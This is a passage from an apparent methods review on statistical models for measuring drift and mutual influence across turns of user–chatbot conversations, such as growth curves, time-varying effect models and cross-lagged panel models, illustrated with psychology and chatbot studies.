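The basic model treats residuals as independent, meaning that one message scoring above the user's line doesn't make the next more likely to do so. This is rarely true of conversations, since someone who is upset at turn 12 will probably still be upset at turn 13.

Analysts can allow for this by letting the correlation between residuals shrink as turns get further apart. If it is 0.5 for neighbouring turns, it might be 0.25 for turns two apart and 0.125 for turns three apart. Without such a term, a temporary run of high scores near the end of a conversation can look like a lasting upward trend. The model then overestimates $\tau_1$, and some users seem to be drifting when their scores have only risen temporarily.

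### Turns within sessions within people

Many users return for more sessions, and mood can move in one direction during a session and in the other from one session to the next. Kim, Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Analyzing Time-Varying Associations between Physical Activity and Affect*, set out a three-level model for EMA data that also suits chat logs if sessions take the place of days:

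$$Y_{ist} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 s + u_{0i} + u_{1i}t + u_{2i}s + v_{is} + e_{ist}$$

Now $t$ counts turns since the start of the session and $s$ counts sessions since the user's first. $\beta_1$ is the average drift within a session, and $\beta_2$ is the average change from one session to the next at the same turn. User $i$ departs from these averages by $u_{1i}$ and $u_{2i}$. The term $v_{is}$ raises or lowers all of a user's scores in one session, as a bad day would.

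Suppose a user's distress falls by 0.1 points per turn in every session, but each session starts 0.5 points higher than the one before. Their $\beta_1$ would be −0.1 and $\beta_2$ would be +0.5. They seem to feel better by the end of each chat but worse as the month goes on, and a study of single sessions would detect only the improvement.

### Curves and bends

Drift may not follow a straight line. In the earlier example of a belief whose gains partly wear off, the total reaches about 3.3 points after 10 replies and levels off near 5. A straight line through the start and the tenth reply would predict almost 20 points by the sixtieth reply.

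The simplest curve is a quadratic, which adds a term $b_{2i}t^2$ so that the slope changes at a constant rate. The families in the coping study improved quickly after the therapy and then more slowly, and a quadratic captured this. But every quadratic eventually reverses direction. If the slope starts at 0.02 per turn and $b_{2i}$ is −0.0005, the curve peaks at turn 20 and then falls, even if the real scores have only levelled off. Other curves can approach a ceiling without reversing, but Curran-Bauer Analytics, in *How can I define nonlinear trajectories in a growth curve model?*, caution that these models need more complex estimation methods.

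A piecewise model joins straight lines at points called knots. With one knot at turn $k$, it is

$$Y_{it} = b_{0i} + b_{1i}t + b_{2i}\max(0, t-k) + e_{it}$$

The slope is $b_{1i}$ before the knot and $b_{1i} + b_{2i}$ after it. This model suits a change at a known moment, such as the day a company updates its chatbot. Researchers can also look for knots in the data. *The Role of Stressful Parenting and Mineralocorticoid Receptor Haplotypes on Social Development* converted curved trajectories of traits such as empathic concern into straight pieces that met at ages 16 and 20. If researchers choose a knot because the data seem to bend there, they need new data to test whether the bend is real.

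Miller and colleagues found that 56% of the studies they reviewed fitted only one shape. They recommend always comparing at least two, because a model can pass the usual tests of fit and still have the wrong shape. Even with two measurements per person, researchers can compare a straight line with no change. All these shapes describe how the score changes with time. If the influence of the assistant's replies changes, researchers need a model whose coefficients vary with time.

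### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

A straight line can also predict impossible values. Suppose a judge flags 70% of a user's messages as distressed at the start, and the rate rises by one percentage point per turn. Beyond 30 turns, the line predicts rates above 100%.

The usual remedy is to model the log-odds instead. If $p_{it}$ is the probability that the judge flags the message, then

$$\ln\left(\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}}\right) = b_{0i} + b_{1i}t$$

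The left-hand side, called the logit, can take any value, while $p_{it}$ always stays between 0 and 1. A logit slope of 0.048 gives the same initial rise of about one percentage point per turn from 70%. But the curve flattens as it rises, reaching about 91% after 30 turns and 98% after 60.

Changing the scale can change which user seems to be drifting faster. If one user's rate of flagged messages goes from 5% to 10% and another's from 50% to 60%, the second has the bigger rise in percentage points. On the logit scale, the first rises by 0.75 and the second by only 0.41. Both scales are valid, so researchers should choose one before they see the results and also report the change in percentages.

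Scores on a short scale, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 4, need a similar approach. Analysts can use a cumulative link model, which models the odds of scoring above each step of the scale, usually with one slope shared by all the steps. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety when users have delusions or are in distress, used cumulative link models for its ordered ratings and a logit model for its yes-or-no outcome. It also gave each conversation and each persona its own random intercept.

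A logarithm works well for quantities that have a minimum but no maximum, such as message length. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) followed 19 people who used a companion chatbot for 14 days. The account they gave at the start of each session became 3.4% shorter per day, which would make it about 36% shorter on day 14 than on day 1.

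### How many people and how many turns?

The precision of the average slope depends on how many people take part, how many turns each contributes and how much their true slopes differ. For $N$ people with $T$ equally spaced turns each, its variance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\beta}_1) \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(\tau_1^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{T(T^2-1)/12}\right)$$

Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, derive the expression in $T$ for the sum of the squared distances of the turns from the middle of the conversation. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The table uses a scale from 0 to 1, a residual standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.2, and a slope standard deviation $\tau_1$ of 0.01.

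| People | Turns each | Standard error of the average slope |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.00242 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.00127 |
| 100 | 34 | 0.00106 |
| 100 | 68 | 0.00101 |
| 200 | 34 | 0.00075 |

Going from 34 turns to 68 barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of people cuts it by 29%. By turn 34 the researchers already know each person's slope fairly well, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether these 100 people are typical. Even with unlimited turns, the standard error would not fall below 0.001. When conversations are short, doubling the turns helps more than doubling the people, since going from 10 turns to 20 nearly halves the standard error.

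A study with 100 people and 34 turns per conversation has about an 80% chance of detecting an average slope of 0.003 per turn, or a rise of 0.1 over the conversation. It could easily miss a smaller average drift.

The precision of a slope depends more on how long the measurements continue than on how close together they are. If researchers score all 34 turns, the standard error of one person's slope is 0.0035. Scoring every second turn raises it to 0.0050, but scoring only the first 17 raises it to 0.0099. The advantage of a longer stretch depends on the drift continuing at the same rate.

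These calculations assume independent residuals. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average slope for 100 people and 34 turns rises only from 0.00106 to about 0.00115. The standard error of each person's slope rises more, from 0.0035 to about 0.0057.

Identifying which users are drifting takes more data than estimating an average. Brandmaier, von Oertzen and colleagues (2018), in *Precision, Reliability, and Effect Size of Slope Variance*, discuss growth rate reliability, the share of the variation in people's estimated slopes that reflects real differences. In the example above, it is 0.89 with 34 turns but only 0.17 with 10, so after 10 turns most of the differences between users' estimated slopes are noise. Multilevel models allow for this by pulling uncertain slopes towards the average. If the average is zero and a user's own scores suggest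 a slope of 0.03, the model's estimate would be about 0.005 after 10 turns and 0.027 after 34.

Leaving out the random slopes can make a borderline result look very strong. If an analyst gives each user a random intercept but assumes that everyone drifts at the same rate, the reported standard error for 100 people and 34 turns would be about 0.0004 instead of 0.00106. An average slope of 0.002 would then appear to be five standard errors from zero, when it is actually just under two.

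### A field study of stress chatbots

In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a growth model to study how people's mood changed within and across chatbot sessions. They recruited 60 adults with everyday stress from a university community and scheduled 13 sessions for each, one every other day. Half used a chatbot that remembered only their past conversations, and the other half used one that also received sleep, heart rate and activity data from a smart ring. Assignment depended partly on which flyer people had answered and whether a ring was available, so it was not random.

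At each session, participants recalled a recent stressful situation, wrote about it and rated how they felt. They then chatted and rated their feelings again. One of the ratings was valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels, on a scale from 1 to 9 that the researchers converted to 0 to 1. They had ratings from before and after the chat for 769 sessions. For one group, their model is

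$$Y_{isp} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 p + \beta_3 ps + u_i + e_{isp}$$

where $s$ is the session number and $p$ is 0 before the chat and 1 after it. Feelings before the chat change by $\beta_1$ per session. The within-session change is $\beta_2$ at the start of the study and grows by $\beta_3$ with each session. The full model has extra terms that let all of these differ between the two chatbots.

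With the conversation-only chatbot, valence rose during sessions by 0.101 at the start of the study, or about 0.8 points on the original scale. This gain grew by 0.0074 per session (standard error 0.0038), which was just enough to be statistically significant. It would be natural to conclude that the chatbot became more helpful as it got to know people. But valence before the chat was falling by 0.0070 per session, almost exactly as fast as the gain was growing. The coefficients imply these average ratings on the original scale:

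| What the chatbot remembered | Session | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations only | 1 | 4.83 | 5.70 |
| Conversations only | 13 | 4.16 | 5.74 |
| Conversations and ring data | 1 | 5.53 | 6.09 |
| Conversations and ring data | 13 | 4.67 | 5.81 |

People who used the conversation-only chatbot felt about the same at the end of session 13 as at the end of session 1. Their gain during session 13 was larger only because they started it lower. Quan and colleagues found a similar link in their own study, where valence rose by 1.3 points in sessions that began low and fell by 0.1 in sessions that began high. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, since an unusually low rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever happens in between.

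It is unclear why people started lower in later sessions. They may have recalled worse situations or become more candid, or the term may have got harder. Scores on a separate 40-point stress questionnaire fell over 12 sessions, by about 0.8 points with the conversation-only chatbot and 3.1 with the ring chatbot, so they don't suggest that people's lives were becoming more stressful. The 2.3-point difference between the groups was not significant, and the ring group had started with higher stress, so its scores had more room to fall.

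The two chatbots did not differ significantly in the size of the within-session gain or in how fast it grew. This is weak evidence that they work equally well, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in growth, about −0.012 to 0.009 per session, includes differences larger than the growth itself. The model has a random intercept for each participant but no random slopes, so the standard errors for change across sessions are probably too small. The fall in valence before the chat and the growth in the gain may therefore be less certain than they look.

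### Why a slope does not identify a cause

A growth curve describes how scores change over time but does not identify the cause. In MEM-STRESS, participants recalled something stressful just before their first rating, so their mood might have recovered over the next quarter of an hour without a chatbot. No group did something else instead, such as taking a walk, so the within-session rise cannot be attributed to either chatbot.

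Random assignment helps only with the comparison that the researchers randomised. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot that gave relationship advice, two of them personalised. Among the 992 people who completed all five daily sessions, closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session (standard error 0.02). The slopes for the personalised versions differed from this by only 0.03 and −0.02, each with a standard error of 0.03. This is good evidence that personalisation made little difference to how fast closeness grew over those five days.

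The shared rise of 0.15 is harder to explain. Akbulut and colleagues attribute it to repeated exposure to the chatbot. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the rise could also come from answering the same questions every day. Separating these explanations would require a group that answered the questions without chatting.

Adding the assistant's behaviour to the growth curve doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose researchers score how sympathetic each reply is and find that distress rises fastest among users who receive the most sympathy. The slopes would be the same whether sympathy was increasing the distress or the assistant was responding to people who were already getting worse.

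## What if an effect changes as the conversation goes on?

A growth curve describes how a user's score changes, but not whether the score's link with the assistant's replies changes too. A user might shrug off the assistant's agreement in the first few turns and rely on it an hour later. Psychologists estimate changes like this with a time-varying effect model (TVEM), a regression whose coefficients are smooth functions of time:

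$$Y_{it} = b_0(t) + b_1(t)X_{it} + e_{it}$$

In ordinary regression, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are single numbers, but here each is a curve. The height of $b_1(t)$ is the expected difference in $Y$ at time $t$ between two people whose $X$ differs by one point. In a chat log, the predictor is the score of the previous reply, $X_{i,t-1}$.

If analysts measure $X$ as a deviation from its average at each turn, $b_0(t)$ is the average score at that turn, much like a growth curve with no fixed shape. $b_0(t)$ and $b_1(t)$ can follow different patterns. For example, average certainty could stay at 60 out of 100 throughout while $b_1(t)$ climbs, or rise every turn while $b_1(t)$ stays flat.

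### Agreement at turn 5 and turn 40

Suppose a judge rates each reply's agreement with a user's belief from 0 to 10 and the user's certainty from 0 to 100. The coefficient for agreement is 0.2 up to turn 15 and then rises by 0.056 per turn. The table compares users whose last reply scored 8 for agreement with those whose last reply scored 3.

| Turn | True coefficient | True difference in certainty | Difference implied by a constant coefficient |
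|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 1.60 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

If every conversation runs for 40 turns and agreement varies by the same amount at each turn, a model with a constant coefficient will estimate it at about 0.67. This is the correct average, but it is more than three times the true value at turn 5 and less than half the true value at turn 40. The estimate also depends on how long people chat. If nine in ten users stopped after turn 15, it would be 0.31, even though the coefficient at each turn would be the same.

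*Dyadic Synchrony and Responsiveness Within the Context of Elevated Autism Likelihood* (Kellerman, Janis and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind, in which lung cancer patients reported on their quality of life up to 28 times in the two weeks after surgery. Conventional models showed no difference between treatment groups, but a time-varying effect model (TVEM) showed one by day 4. A flexible model gives researchers more chances to find a difference, so such a result is more convincing if they planned the analysis in advance.

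### Knots and the smoothing penalty

The coefficient in the example is a simple spline, a curve made of pieces that meet at knots. It has one knot, at turn 15, where two straight lines meet. Most TVEMs use cubic pieces, which join without a visible corner. One way to write such a curve is

$$b_1(t) = a_0 + a_1t + a_2t^2 + a_3t^3 + \sum_k c_k\max(0, t-\kappa_k)^3$$

where each $\kappa_k$ is a knot. Each term in the sum is zero until its knot and can bend the curve after it. Multiplying every term by $X$ gives a set of ordinary predictors, so a computer can estimate the whole curve by regression.

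The knots in a time-varying effects model only make the curve flexible. Unlike the knots in a piecewise growth curve, they don't mark real events. *Fitting time-varying effects models* (Dziak, 2023) illustrates this with simulated data from 300 people over seven days. Choosing the number of knots by AIC, a common criterion for comparing models, gave five when the maximum was five and ten when it was ten, but the two curves looked almost identical.

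With many knots, a curve can start to follow random noise. Software usually prevents this with a smoothing penalty. It builds the curve from overlapping bumps with heights $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and chooses the heights that minimise

$$\sum_{i,t}\left(Y_{it} - b_0(t) - b_1(t)X_{i,t-1}\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_k (h_{k+1} - h_k)^2$$

with a similar penalty for $b_0(t)$. The first part is smaller when the model fits the data closely, and the second is smaller when neighbouring bumps have similar heights. A very large $\lambda$ makes the coefficient constant, while $\lambda = 0$ lets it wiggle freely. The software chooses $\lambda$ from the data. As Dziak explains in *Time-Varying Effect Models*, the manual for the R package tvem, the exact choice of knots then matters little, and the default is 20.

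Where there are few messages, the penalty pulls the curve towards the level of the nearest well-measured turns. A curve that flattens after turn 30 may therefore mean that the association has stopped changing, or only that few users got that far.

### Robust standard errors

Analysts usually plot each coefficient with a 95% confidence band around it. The tvem package fits the curves as if all messages were independent and then corrects the standard errors with a "sandwich" formula:

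$$\widehat{V} = A^{-1}\left(\sum_i s_i s_i^\top\right)A^{-1}$$

The software computes $s_i$ by multiplying each of user $i$'s residuals by the predictors for that turn and adding up the results. $A$ reflects how much information the predictors carry. Unrelated residuals partly cancel out in the sum, but if a user scores above the curve turn after turn, the sum is large, which increases the standard errors without changing the coefficients.

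Treating turns in the same conversation as independent can produce many false findings. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 conversations between people and language models. Of 65 associations that looked significant when every turn was treated as independent, 30 (46%) were no longer significant under a method that resampled whole conversations and corrected for correlation between turns. That percentage may not be typical, because the conversations came from four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the data. In three public collections of human dialogue, at most 5.3% of the associations lost significance.

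The sandwich formula needs a fair number of users because it estimates uncertainty from the differences between them. If people return for more sessions, researchers should also group the turns by user rather than by conversation. They can instead model the dependence directly, as in a growth curve. *Stress-Symptom Interaction in Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, a study of 74 patients, gave each patient a random intercept and let neighbouring days be correlated.

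### Quitting smoking

Smoking researchers have used TVEMs with EMA data to find when different risks matter most. In *A time-varying model of the dynamics of smoking lapse*, Potter, Haaland and colleagues (2021) followed 325 adults for 28 days after they quit. They estimated how strongly eight factors, such as stress and the urge to smoke, were associated with a lapse at each point in that period.

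Negative affect and motivation had stable associations with lapses. Confidence in staying abstinent was most strongly associated with lapses between days 3 and 8. Urges were most strongly associated with lapses between days 4 and 10 and again near the end. Stress was the only factor associated with lapses on the quit day. People's expectations about smoking became a stronger predictor as the weeks passed.

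With eight curves over 28 days, some peaks could easily arise by chance, so the exact windows need replication. The stable association for negative affect also differs from *Time-varying processes involved in smoking lapse in a randomized trial* (2014), which found that the effect increased over time.

### Mothers and infants at play

Kellerman and colleagues applied the method to pairs of people. They filmed 167 mothers playing with their 12-month-old infants for three minutes. In 95 pairs, the infant had an older sibling with autism, which raises the infant's own chance of autism. The other 72 infants had no such family history. Research assistants recorded each partner's gaze, smiles and sounds. A pair was in synchrony when the two did something together, such as smiling, or when one responded to the other within three seconds.

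The researchers expected synchrony to increase during play, but it stayed fairly stable. In pairs without a family history, its estimated prevalence was 38% to 39% for most of the session and fell to 35% at the end. In pairs with a family history, it started at 40% and ended at 31%, and was lower than in the first group for most of the session. Kellerman and colleagues describe an earlier study of married couples, which found that partners became more in sync over five minutes, in cycles.

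The infant study's predictor was family history, which stayed the same while its coefficient could change. A chat study would instead use the assistant's latest reply, whose effect is harder to interpret because the reply depends on the user.

### When does a curve show real change?

Most published bands are pointwise, meaning that each 95% interval applies only to one moment. In the infant study, the pairs that included one of the 14 children later diagnosed with autism had significantly lower odds of synchrony than typically developing children's pairs only between 104 and 153 seconds. This doesn't establish that the difference emerged late, or that it was larger then than at 60 seconds, because the band was wide. Even at the lowest point of the curve, the odds ratio was 0.71 with an interval of 0.53 to 0.96.

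The same mistake is easy to make with chat data. Suppose the coefficient for agreement is 0.2 at turn 5, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7, and 0.8 at turn 40, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.5. Only the later interval excludes zero, but if the two estimates are independent, the interval for their difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.5, so the data are compatible with no change.

Checking the effect at many turns also raises the chance of a false positive. If agreement had no effect and the estimates at 39 turns were independent, at least one 95% interval would exclude zero 86% of the time. Smoothing makes neighbouring estimates correlated, so the real risk is lower, but still above 5%. A simultaneous band accounts for this because it is designed to contain the entire curve 95% of the time. *PS-SiZer map to investigate significant features of body-weight profile changes*, a study of people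 with HIV, constructs simultaneous limits for repeated measurements.

Comparing a model with a constant coefficient to one with a varying coefficient can also mislead, though it seems simpler. In Dziak's simulated data, one predictor had a constant effect by design, but the AIC still favoured letting it vary. The BIC, a stricter criterion, favoured the constant. Neither criterion accounts for the correlation between observations from the same person. A more direct approach is to resample whole users many times, refit the model each time and see how much $b_1(40) - b_1(5)$ varies.

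### Few late turns and a choice of clocks

Cumulative harm would be most visible in late turns, but these tend to have the least data. If 1,000 users reach turn 5 and 50 reach turn 40, the standard error at turn 40 is about 4.5 times as large as at turn 5, before any smoothing. Users who stay that long may also differ from those who leave earlier.

Even very large studies can have little data from later sessions. Rallis, Petrovich and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of treatment response between college students*, used TVEMs to study 101,354 students at university counselling centres. They kept only the first 20 sessions because so few students attended more, and 2,186 reached the twentieth. Students with recent suicidal thoughts began about 0.7 points more distressed than those without, on a scale from 0 to 4, and much of that gap disappeared within 10 to 12 sessions. Among students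 who started with high distress, the bands after session 15 were too wide to detect small differences between groups.

Rallis and colleagues measured time in sessions, while Potter and colleagues used days since quitting. The choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. If influence depends on elapsed time, a curve plotted against turns will blend different stages. Counting from the first mention of the belief may also be more informative than counting from the start of the conversation, because two users at turn 40 may be at very different stages if one raised the belief at turn 2 and the other at turn 38.

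### A changing association is not a changing effect

An estimated coefficient can rise even if the assistant's influence stays the same. Suppose the true effect of agreement is 1 throughout, but the judge scores agreement more accurately as it gets more context. If the share of variation in its scores that reflects real differences in agreement rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the estimated coefficient will rise from about 0.3 to about 0.9.

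Something similar probably happened in *Time-varying model of engagement with digital self reporting* (Sobolev, Anand and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether 573 smokers answered survey prompts. A person's average response rate so far became a stronger predictor of their next response over time. This could happen even if people's habits stayed the same, because an average over 100 prompts measures those habits better than an average over five. A running average of the assistant's agreement would have the same problem.

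Sobolev and colleagues also caution that a TVEM cannot distinguish within-person from between-person effects. Entering each user's average agreement and the departures from that average as separate predictors helps, but doesn't remove confounding by conditions that change over time, such as distress.

The topic of conversation could also produce a rising curve. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that chatbots had a greater impact on users' sentiment when the topic was negative. If conversations tend to move towards negative topics, the average association will strengthen with turn number even if it is constant within each topic.

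Random assignment makes some of these curves easier to interpret. In the 2014 smoking trial, medicines had a larger advantage over placebo early in the attempt to quit than later. Because the medicines were randomly assigned, this is evidence that their causal effect changed over time. The trial did not randomise cravings, so the rising curve for craving shows only an association.

### Time-varying mediation

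Researchers might randomly assign users to a more agreeable assistant and ask how much of its effect on certainty comes through agreement in the replies. Cai, Coffman and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation and inference for the mediation effect in a time-varying mediation model*, provide a method for this kind of question. With $Z_i = 1$ for users given the agreeable version and 0 for the others, the model for a chat study would be

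$$X_{it} = \alpha_0(t) + \alpha(t)Z_i + u_{it}$$

$$Y_{it} = \beta_0(t) + \gamma(t)Z_i + \beta(t)X_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

Here $\alpha(t)$ is the effect of the assigned version on agreement, $\beta(t)$ is the link between agreement and the next certainty score, and $\gamma(t)$ is the version's effect on certainty through any other route. The mediated effect at turn $t$ is $\alpha(t-1)\beta(t)$. If the agreeable version always scores 3 points higher on agreement and $\beta(t)$ follows the earlier example, the mediated effect is 0.6 points of certainty at turn 5 and 4.8 at turn 40.

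Cai and colleagues developed the method for a smoking trial in which people answered prompts every morning and evening for five weeks. They wanted to know whether treatment changed people's negative affect and, through it, their weariness with trying to quit. The model assumes that the link between mediator and outcome is the same in both groups. Randomisation prevents confounding of $\alpha(t)$ but not of $\beta(t)$, because users of the same version may receive different amounts of agreement for reasons related to their certainty.

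### Has anyone tried this with chatbots?

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no published study that fits a TVEM to chatbot turns. The closest, *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026), uses a simpler model in which an association can change only along a straight line. It measures how closely users and GPT-4o matched each other's use of function words, such as pronouns and articles, in 1,319 English conversations. To isolate matching specific to a conversation, it compares each message with the other party's previous message and with a random message from another conversation.

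Users' extra similarity to their own assistant averaged 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew by 0.004 per turn over the first ten turns analysed. Without the first of those turns, the growth was 0.002 per turn and no longer significant. The assistant's extra similarity to its user was 0.171 in its first reply and then stayed near 0.068. A straight line fitted to all of the assistant's turns fell by 0.005 per turn, but without the first reply the slope was almost zero. A TVEM could show the early drop and the flat stretch in one curve.

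Chen and colleagues measured wording rather than belief, and stopped at turn 10 because later data were sparse. The conversations averaged about 18 turns, so even the full log would contain relatively little evidence about turn 40.

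## Do user and assistant amplify each other?

A gloomy message may draw a gloomy reply, which may make the user's next message gloomier still. The regressions in the last two sections explain only the user's score, so they cannot represent this loop. Doing so takes two equations, one for each party:

$$Y_{it} = a_Y + \phi_Y Y_{i,t-1} + \gamma_Y X_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

$$X_{it} = a_X + \phi_X X_{i,t-1} + \gamma_X Y_{i,t-1} + u_{it}$$

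As before, $Y_{it}$ is the score of the user's message and $X_{it}$ is the score of the assistant's reply. The autoregressive effects, $\phi_Y$ and $\phi_X$, measure how much of each party's previous score carries over. Of the two cross-lagged effects, $\gamma_Y$ links the assistant's last reply to the user's next message, and $\gamma_X$ links the user's last message to the assistant's next reply.

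When the score measures mood, psychologists call $\phi_Y$ affective inertia. If it is 0.2, a fifth of an unusually bad mood remains after one turn and 4% after two. If it is 0.9, the mood takes more than six turns to fade by half. Inertia also determines how far repeated small effects add up. In the earlier example of a false belief, a tenth of the accumulated effect wore off each turn, which is an autoregressive effect of 0.9, so with half a point added per reply, the total levelled off at 5 points.

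EMA researchers use similar equations for moods that affect each other. *Intraindividual time-varying dynamic network of affects* (Pooseh, Kalisch and colleagues, 2024) describes how stress may raise anxiety, which then raises stress. In theory, this loop could sustain itself and leave a person with lasting anxiety. The model also includes outside events, which affect the moods but do not depend on them. An assistant's replies can't serve as outside events in this model because they depend on what the user writes.

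### Stable differences that look like influence

The cross-lagged panel model fits the two equations to everyone's scores at once. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) cites a review of 270 articles in which this model made up more than 90% of the models used to study two-way relationships. Its main weakness is that stable differences between people can look like influence.

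Suppose that half of the variation in each party's scores comes from stable differences between users, and the rest is random noise. Some users are gloomier than others on average and get gloomier replies, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two stable levels. Neither party influences the other, and no mood carries over from one turn to the next. The model would still estimate autoregressive effects of 0.40 and cross-lagged effects of 0.24 in both directions, because a single noisy message is a poor guide to a user's usual mood. The assistant's last reply provides more information about that usual mood, so it helps predict the user's next message without having affected it.

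*The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* formalises this kind of artefact. It uses imperfect measurement, regression to the mean and a general association between two traits to explain several published findings, including one on loneliness and social anxiety. *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?* describes how the same problem could arise in research on students' confidence and their reliance on AI.

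The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model (RI-CLPM) deals with stable differences by splitting each score into three parts:

$$Y_{it} = \mu_{Yt} + I_{Yi} + y_{it}, \qquad X_{it} = \mu_{Xt} + I_{Xi} + x_{it}$$

Here $\mu_{Yt}$ is the average of all users at turn $t$, $I_{Yi}$ is how far user $i$ usually is from that average, and $y_{it}$ is the departure from the user's own expected level at that turn. The parts of $X_{it}$ have the same meanings for the assistant. Researchers then apply the two equations to the departures:

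$$y_{it} = \phi_Y y_{i,t-1} + \gamma_Y x_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

$$x_{it} = \phi_X x_{i,t-1} + \gamma_X y_{i,t-1} + u_{it}$$

Now $\gamma_Y$ measures change within a person. If a reply is one point more negative than this user normally gets, $\gamma_Y$ is how much more negative than usual the user's next message tends to be. In the invented example, all four estimates would correctly be about zero.

The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. Usami fitted both models to six waves of data from 4,671 adolescents on how much smoking they saw in films and how much they smoked. The estimated cross-lagged effects differed in size, statistical significance and sign. The gap between the two models' estimates tends to be larger when stable differences between people account for more of the variation. In a study of Tokyo teenagers, these stable differences accounted for about 25% of the variation in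 depressive symptoms at age 10 and 75% of the variation in body mass index.

Married couples are a useful comparison because spouses may also affect each other's mood. *Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults* applied the RI-CLPM to couples in China, the United States and England. Husbands' and wives' stable levels of depression had correlations of 0.31 to 0.52, so depressed people tended to have depressed spouses. But the cross-lagged effects between spouses' departures from their usual levels were only 0.007 to 0.064, and in the main analysis they were significant only in England. Spouses were mostly similar in their long-term levels, and there was little sign that a change in one spread to the other by the next survey.

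Statisticians still disagree about which model should be the default. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* fitted the plain model to randomly chosen pairs of correlated variables and found evidence for causal effects in almost every case. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* also rejects the plain model, whereas *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* objects to using the RI-CLPM routinely. The RI-CLPM removes stable confounders only if its assumptions hold, and it does not remove confounders that change over time, such as distress (*Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*). Rohrer and Murayama (2023) advise researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before choosing a model.

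The RI-CLPM assumes that each user's expected score stays a fixed distance from the average, so everyone's expected scores move in parallel. This is especially awkward for research on cumulative harm, because if some users drift upwards and others downwards, part of that drift will look like inertia or influence. Usami describes an alternative, the latent curve model with structured residuals, which gives each person a growth curve and applies the lagged equations to deviations from that curve.

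### Long series from few people

The RI-CLPM needs at least three measurements per person, and Usami notes that studies of this kind typically have two to six. A chat log may have hundreds. Dynamic structural equation models suit such long series. Like the RI-CLPM, they estimate each user's usual level, but they can also let inertia and cross-lagged effects differ between users. The software uses Bayesian methods and can handle missing data and unevenly spaced measurements.

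As with slopes, an average effect can hide a vulnerable minority. An average $\gamma_Y$ of 0.05 could mean that replies affect everyone slightly, or that they have an effect of 0.5 on one user in ten and none on the rest.

Estimating those individual effects takes a lot of data. Pooseh and colleagues simulated EMA data and found that common study designs may often have too few observations to estimate one person's effects well. The estimates were also sensitive to noise. Adding variables makes this harder, because a model with $k$ moods and one outside influence needs $k^2 + 2k$ average coefficients, which is 8 for two moods and 24 for four.

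They restart the process each morning, so the first mood of the day does not depend on the last one of the previous evening. Researchers can do the same with chat logs by restarting the process at each session. Otherwise, the model treats Friday's first message as though it directly followed Tuesday's last reply.

Subtracting each user's average from their scores and running ordinary regressions on what remains gives biased results when series are short, because the average includes the same scores that the regression compares. One unusually high score raises the average and makes the neighbouring scores look low. With no true carry-over, the estimated autoregressive effect would be about −0.33 with four messages per person, −0.11 with ten and −0.03 with 40. The RI-CLPM avoids this bias because it treats each user's usual level as unknown instead of equating it with the observed average.

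### Chatting compared with journaling

In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner and colleagues estimated how much the user and the assistant influenced each other in real conversations. In late 2023 and early 2024, 334 people each had three conversations with GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to be empathic and therapeutic. Each conversation lasted about five minutes and began with an assigned topic, such as gratitude, guilt or a time when someone had hurt the person's feelings. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics, spending about a minute on each. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation or entry.

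People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics the groups shared. The advantage was about 7 points larger for negative topics than for positive ones. But the researchers report randomising only the topics, not who chatted and who journaled. The chat group averaged 45 years old and was 43% women, while the journaling group averaged 37 and was 62% women. The larger advantage on negative topics remained after adjusting for age, gender, education and depression. The two groups' opening messages were also similar in length and sentiment, which suggests they approached the task in much the same way.

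The timing of the happiness ratings could also explain some of the difference. Someone who journaled about a painful memory gave a rating after about a minute, while someone who chatted about it had around five minutes to recover before rating.

A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the sentiment of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). It scored each message on its own, so earlier messages could not have affected how it scored later ones. The chatbot partly mirrored its users but was usually more positive. According to the fitted line, a user whose messages averaged 2 would get replies averaging about 5.

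On negative topics, users' sentiment rose by 0.94 points per exchange and the chatbot's by 0.82. On positive topics, users' sentiment fell by 0.37 per exchange, while the chatbot's stayed flat. In both cases, users' sentiment moved towards the middle of the scale. This may be partly due to the opening questions, since an answer to "describe a situation where you felt very low" has little room to become more negative.

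Heffner and colleagues then fitted the two lagged equations, with these results:

| Current sentiment | Effect of own previous sentiment | Effect of the other party's previous sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| User | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Chatbot | 0.18 | 0.35 |

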